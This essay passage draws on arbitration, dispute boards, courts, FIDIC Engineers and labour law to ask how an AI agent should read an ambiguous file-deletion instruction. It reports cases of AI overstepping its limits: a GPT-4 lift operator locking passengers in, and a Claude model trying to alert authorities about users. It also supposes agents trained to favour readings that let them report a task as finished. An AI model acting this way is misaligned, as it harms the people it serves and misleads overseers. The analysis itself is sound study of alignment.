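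A short deadline leaves a human adjudicator less time to read and think, but for an AI agent that reads quickly, it mainly reduces the chance of hearing from the employee. Human institutions' lessons about rushed thinking may therefore matter less to the agent than their lessons about acting before the right person can answer.

### Evidence

The agent can open the folder and read every file, while many emergency arbitrators cannot examine a building site that thoroughly. But the agent has only one sentence about what the employee wants. The quick deciders have fuller evidence of what the parties agreed or what happened, so each scores only 1.

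The emergency arbitrator's situation is still the most instructive of these, because the arbitrator must grant or refuse an order while accepting that the evidence can't show who is right. The balance-of-harm rule suits that position. Courts handle thin evidence differently, through the burden of proof, under which a claimant that can't prove its case loses. An agent could borrow this rule by treating deletion as the claim that needs proof and leaving the folder alone if the evidence falls short. That would be simpler than estimating harms, but it would leave many unneeded files on the drive.

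### Provisional force

If the agent moves the folder to recoverable storage, its choice has nearly the same status as a board's decision or an emergency order, because it holds until the employee overrides it.

If the agent deletes the folder and no copy exists, its decision is as final as the judgment of a last court of appeal, but made without a hearing. The board and the emergency arbitrator would no longer resemble the agent's task on this feature, so their scores would fall from 2 to 0, while the court's would rise from 0 to 2. The totals would then be 6 for the board, 8 for the emergency arbitrator and 5 for the court, leaving the quick deciders only a small lead over the court.

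Much of the case for these models therefore depends on the office's storage system, since the same agent with the same instruction resembles an emergency arbitrator only on a drive where its actions can be undone. An agent also can't justify an irreversible guess by pointing out that adjudicators guess, since the loser of an adjudication can usually recover the money.

### The other six features

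Dispute boards differ most from the agent in how well they know the work. Gould, in *Enforcing a Dispute Board's decision*, explains that board members usually receive a monthly retainer throughout the project, plus a daily fee for visits and hearings, so the parties pay for their familiarity whether or not a dispute arises. An agent often starts each job without that familiarity, as an emergency arbitrator does. An agent that kept notes from earlier jobs in the same office would be more like a dispute board, at much less cost.

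The agent's work is open to a complete review, as a board's decision is, but only if the employee notices it.

Every institution in the table scores 0 on neutrality. An emergency arbitrator must not work for the applicant, whereas an AI agent is supposed to work for its user. Rules about independence therefore carry over badly, and models taken from people who serve one side may fit better.

The agent hears only one side, so SIAC's safeguards for preliminary orders are more relevant to it than the rules for an ordinary hearing. A referee's position is only partly similar to the agent's. Referees hear no formal arguments, but both teams can see the play and complain.

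Most of these deciders issue rulings that someone else has to carry out, while an AI agent may act on its interpretation directly. In an example from He and colleagues, GPT-4 played a lift operator bound by Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to let a human come to harm. After a passenger said that the city was in lockdown because of a deadly virus, a couple asked to go to the lobby, and the model decided to lock them in the lift for their own safety. It let them out only after the researchers told it that some time had passed. A judge who read the First Law the same way would have issued an order, and someone could have appealed before it was carried out.

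Dispute boards also make few decisions. Gould cites 2003 records showing that boards on 340 active contracts had made 1,261 recommendations, or fewer than four per contract. A baseball umpire's workload is closer to an AI agent's, at about 150 called pitches a game, judging by the 2018 error figures. But an umpire with an odd strike zone affects only the games that umpire works. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, point out that a court's reading of the law spreads slowly through later cases, leaving time to correct it, whereas a deployed AI system can repeat a reading across millions of interactions at once. If a model wrongly takes "old" to mean unchanged for a year, it may make that mistake on the same evening in every office that uses it.

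### AI systems that really are arbitrators

Some AI systems do decide disputes between two parties. Since late 2025, the American Arbitration Association and its international division, the International Centre for Dispute Resolution, have offered an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that need no hearing. The system drafts an award from the documents, and a human arbitrator reviews the draft before issuing it.

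The AI arbitrator's role differs from the agent's, though both involve reading unclear words. Like a human arbitrator, it has no client and receives documents from both sides, and its award moves no money until someone pays. A good record in these cases would be evidence that an AI system can weigh two full sets of documents, but much weaker evidence that an agent can safely act on one sentence from its own user.

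### The best case for courts

Courts score only 1 in the table, but the table compares working conditions, while Caputo's case for the court model is about reasoning. In his account, a judge facing a new dispute looks for the relevant rules and past decisions and extends the pattern to the new facts. When past decisions support several answers, the judge chooses among them using values such as justice, and gives reasons that guide later judges.

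Caputo argues that AI systems have the same structure. A model's training data serves as precedent, and each answer it gives is "a kind of holding", the part of a judgment that decides the point. He also matches the stages of training to the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's theory of judging. Dworkin thought a judge should first find the interpretations that fit existing law and then choose the one that best justifies it morally. For Caputo, fit corresponds to pretraining, in which a model learns patterns from an enormous body of text, and justification to the later training that steers it towards chosen principles.

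Caputo recognises that the match is imperfect. Dworkin's judge rejects an interpretation that states no principle of justice, even if it matches the precedents, while a model in pretraining learns whatever patterns the text contains. Caputo also thinks that principles such as "be fair" are too vague to predict what a model will do in a new situation. To remedy this, he proposes that people discuss how a principle applies to many concrete cases and that developers train models on their decisions.

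Suppose developers want a model to learn when websites should restrict what children can see. They could write one case, vary the user's age, and ask people to decide each version. If the decisions change at 18, the model can learn that 18 matters. Caputo, drawing on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, notes that the people don't have to agree on why it matters. Caputo also sees a weakness in the method, which is that experts chose age as the feature to vary. Any two cases are alike in countless ways, and examples alone don't show which similarities should count.

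Caputo's account convincingly describes how developers could write and teach rules, but it fits the reading of a single instruction less well. A judge's holding can bind later judges, but an agent's decision about a folder normally binds nobody, and another copy of the same model may decide the opposite an hour later. The judge also publishes reasons after both sides have argued. Caputo mostly has chatbots in mind and thinks the account should extend to agents, but an agent's decision may be an action, such as deleting a folder.

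The proposal to borrow courts' safeguards has the same limit. In Constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic, He and colleagues identify three stages that resemble parts of a legal system. Developers write principles, as a legislature does. A model then judges which of its answers follow those principles, as a court does. Finally, the developers update the model to produce more answers that follow them, which is a form of enforcement. All three stages happen before any employee gives the model an instruction.

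This training lacks the controls that legal systems place on vague rules. Legislatures leave records of their debates, courts can strike down laws that are too vague, and higher courts review how lower ones interpret the law. In *Statutory Construction & Interpretation for AI*, Nadeem, He and colleagues give a possible example of what can go wrong without such controls. Anthropic had reported that one of its Claude models sometimes tried to alert the authorities when it thought a user was behaving very badly. The researchers suggest that the model may have been following a principle about choosing answers that are less risky for humanity, though their full paper accepts that the cause is hard to establish.

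Besides interpretive instructions, they propose rewriting unclear rules. A model reads a rule under 12 different interpretive instructions, and another process revises the wording to make the readings agree more. They report that this made judgments significantly more consistent. An office could similarly ask several models which of 200 folders count as old under its filing policy, then rewrite the policy wherever their answers differ. That would remove many gaps in advance, but it wouldn't help with a sentence that an employee types at 18:00.

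*Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, a 2026 paper on interpretation in AI alignment, explains why better training would not remove the whole problem. Stated principles don't determine how they apply to a particular case, so someone or something still has to judge it. Training can make that judgment more reliable, but some of it has to wait until the case arises.

Even so, courts' methods of interpretation can help an AI read an instruction, because those methods can be separated from court procedures. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026), by Caputo, Boeglin and others, lists the use of legal interpretation to guide AI reasoning as one of three research directions. In the hotel example, Boeglin would have the assistant weigh the user's words against past bookings and ordinary commercial practice. *Learning societal values from law as part of an AGI* similarly describes legal standards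 as filling gaps at "run-time", when someone applies a rule rather than when someone writes it. A standard such as reasonable care does this without anyone having to list every careless act in advance.

An AI agent can apply a court's methods of interpretation in seconds. UK adjudicators already apply the same contract law as judges in a fraction of the time. An agent can therefore combine the two approaches by reading the instruction as a court would and then deciding what to do about any remaining doubt as an emergency arbitrator would.

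He and colleagues found a tendency that makes this harder. They told their five models to read each rule narrowly and then broadly, picked out the conversations in which the two readings gave opposite answers, and checked which answer each model gave when it wasn't told how to read the rule. On average, all five favoured the broad reading, although most favoured the narrow one on some rules. The models were judging whether chatbot answers complied with rules, so the experiment doesn't show how agents read commands. But an agent that reads "old project files" broadly by default will delete more than a cautious reader would.

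Precedent could also help with a single instruction if the agent remembers earlier ones. Suppose the employee restored a set of reference drawings last month and told the agent that people still used them. When the agent finds another set tonight, it has a precedent from the person with the authority to decide. It still has to work out whether she was protecting drawings in general or only those for buildings under maintenance. Caputo describes this problem with examples. The agent could write down her reason each time, as a court would.

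### The Engineer under a FIDIC contract

The main weakness of dispute boards, referees and emergency arbitrators as models for an AI is that they serve neither side. The FIDIC Engineer, an employee and a contractor bidding for work also deal with unclear or disputed instructions, but they work for someone or, in the bidder's case, hope to.

The employer appoints and pays the Engineer, who still has to decide the contractor's claims against the employer. Clause 3.5 of the 1999 Red Book required the Engineer to consult both parties and try to reach agreement. If that failed, the Engineer had to make "a fair determination in accordance with the Contract". Lee and Zhang of the law firm King & Wood Mallesons point out that under clause 3.7 of the 2017 edition, the Engineer must "act neutrally" and isn't deemed to act for the employer while making the determination.

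For most other purposes, the Engineer does act for the employer. According to FIDIC training slides (2023), some instructions need the employer's approval, but if the Engineer gives one without it, the contractor can treat it as approved. This protects a contractor who has no way to check what the employer told the Engineer. A supplier that receives an order from a company's AI agent would want the same protection.

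FIDIC has struggled to describe this double role. Editions before 1999 required the Engineer to be impartial. The 1999 edition dropped the word, and Howard Kennedy's *The Employers Agent* quotes guidance that the Engineer was no longer "a wholly impartial intermediary" unless the parties added a term saying so. The drafters of the 2017 edition chose "neutrally" to avoid old arguments about "impartially", according to Howard Kennedy's *FIDIC 2017 Books Clause 3 The Engineer*. They meant that the Engineer should treat both parties even-handedly. The Engineer also doesn't need the employer's consent before deciding.

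Contractors still have reason to worry, especially if the Engineer caused the problem. An article in Building describes the fear that an Engineer who issued late approvals or made design errors will always find for the employer. An AI agent that reviews a complaint about something it deleted has a similar conflict of interest, so someone else should check its answer.

The contract also gives the Engineer's determination less force than a dispute board's decision, although both bind the parties for the time being. As corrected by FIDIC (2022), the list of contractor defaults that can lead to termination includes ignoring a board's decision that is still open to challenge, but ignoring the Engineer's determination only once it is final. The distinction is sensible because the board is independent and the employer pays the Engineer.

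The Engineer serves one party but still owes fairness to another. The shop's refund agent is in the same position, because it works for the shop but decides what customers get. In the shared drive case, there is no formal opponent, but the employee's colleagues may need the drawings, so the agent should consider their needs when it reads the employee's instruction.

The comparison is weaker on independence, because the Engineer is usually a separate professional with a reputation to protect. Fenwick Elliott's *The Role of the Engineer in FIDIC Contracts* raises the question of how an employee of the employer could act neutrally, and cites English cases against letting an employer become the decision-maker without an express term. In one, from 2006, a London developer had tried to replace its construction manager with itself. A shop can do something close to this by rewriting its AI agent's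 instructions overnight to refuse more refunds.

### The employee who must obey now and grieve later

In unionised American workplaces, an employee who thinks an order breaks the union contract must usually carry it out and complain afterwards. Harry Shulman, who decided disputes between Ford and its workers' union, gave the classic statement of this rule in a 1944 ruling. He wrote that "an industrial plant is not a debating society" and that production can't wait for a grievance procedure to finish. He thought somebody had to be in charge in the meantime, and that it should be the supervisor because the supervisor is responsible for production.

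Shulman applied the rule even to orders that clearly broke the contract, because what seems clear to one side may not seem so to the other. He thought this was fair because the employee could win compensation later through the grievance procedure. That reasoning explains his exception for orders involving an unusual health hazard or a similar sacrifice, since back pay can't undo a serious injury.

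American safety law has a similar exception. In 1974 two maintenance workers at a Whirlpool factory in Ohio refused to step onto a wire screen high above the floor, 12 days after a colleague had fallen through it and died. The company sent them home without pay for the rest of the shift and reprimanded them. In 1980 the US Supreme Court upheld a regulation protecting workers in that position. A worker may refuse if a reasonable person would see a real danger of death or serious injury, there is no time to use the normal official channels, and there is no reasonable alternative. Where possible, the worker must first ask the employer to fix the danger.

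This model accounts for the employee's authority over her own files, which a model based on a neutral decider cannot do. Suppose the agent warns her that the folder may contain the only set of drawings, and she replies that she knows and still wants it deleted. An arbitrator would consider whether she was right. The agent should normally delete the folder, and can record its concern. It should hold back only if the harm would be serious and impossible to repair, for example if the drawings showed where gas pipes ran under an occupied building and she seemed not to realise it.

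But "obey now, grieve later" assumes that the worker understands the order. Shulman's workers knew what the supervisor wanted and objected to it. The agent doesn't object to clearing the drive, but it doesn't know which folders the instruction covers. If it treats a doubtful reading as an order, it will be following its own guess. The rule helps only after the employee who gave the instruction has explained what she means.

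The safety exception also needs changing, because it protects the worker's own body and the agent has no body. An equivalent for the agent would have to protect other people from its actions. This could make refusals more common unless the threshold stays high enough that the agent can't refuse a deletion merely because it can imagine a disaster.

### The contractor who must ask before bidding

American courts have a rule for bidders on government contracts who face unclear instructions. In *Beacon Construction* (1963), a dispute about weatherstripping, the contractor had relied on its own reading of inconsistent documents. The US Court of Claims held that a bidder who sees an obvious and significant omission or inconsistency must ask the government about it "if he intends to bridge the crevasse in his own favor". A bidder who stays silent can't later insist on the favourable reading.

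The contractor doesn't have to find every ambiguity. If the problem was hidden and the contractor's reading was reasonable, courts generally decide against the government, because it wrote the documents. So judges first consider whether the problem was obvious. If it was, they don't go on to consider whether the contractor's reading was reasonable.

The test for obviousness is objective, so a bidder has a duty to ask about a glaring conflict between two drawings even if it never noticed the conflict. This addresses the agent's most common failure in the experiments described earlier, missing the gap altogether. The neutral deciders offer little help with that failure, because a dispute reaches them only after one of the parties has noticed the gap.

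On the shared drive, "clear off" is obviously ambiguous, so the agent should ask what it means before it touches anything. If the office uses "old" in a special sense that the agent had no way to discover, the ambiguity is hidden, and the mistake is mostly the employee's responsibility. But assigning responsibility doesn't bring back the lost drawings, so the agent should also ask about less obvious doubts before it does anything that can't be reversed.

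Another strength of this model is that the bidder asks before construction starts, when acting on the answer costs least. The agent can copy this by reading the whole list of folders first and sending its questions together at 18:05, instead of discovering the difficult folder at 19:55.

The bidder has a motive to choose the cheaper reading, which lets it offer a lower price and perhaps charge more later. The rule exists partly to stop that. An agent may lack this motive, since it makes no profit from its reading, but training may have taught it to favour whichever reading lets it report the task as finished.

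Federal bidding rules also require the government to send its answer to every other bidder who needs it. An office with several AI agents could do the same, so that when the employee tells one agent what "old" means, the others don't have to ask her again or guess.
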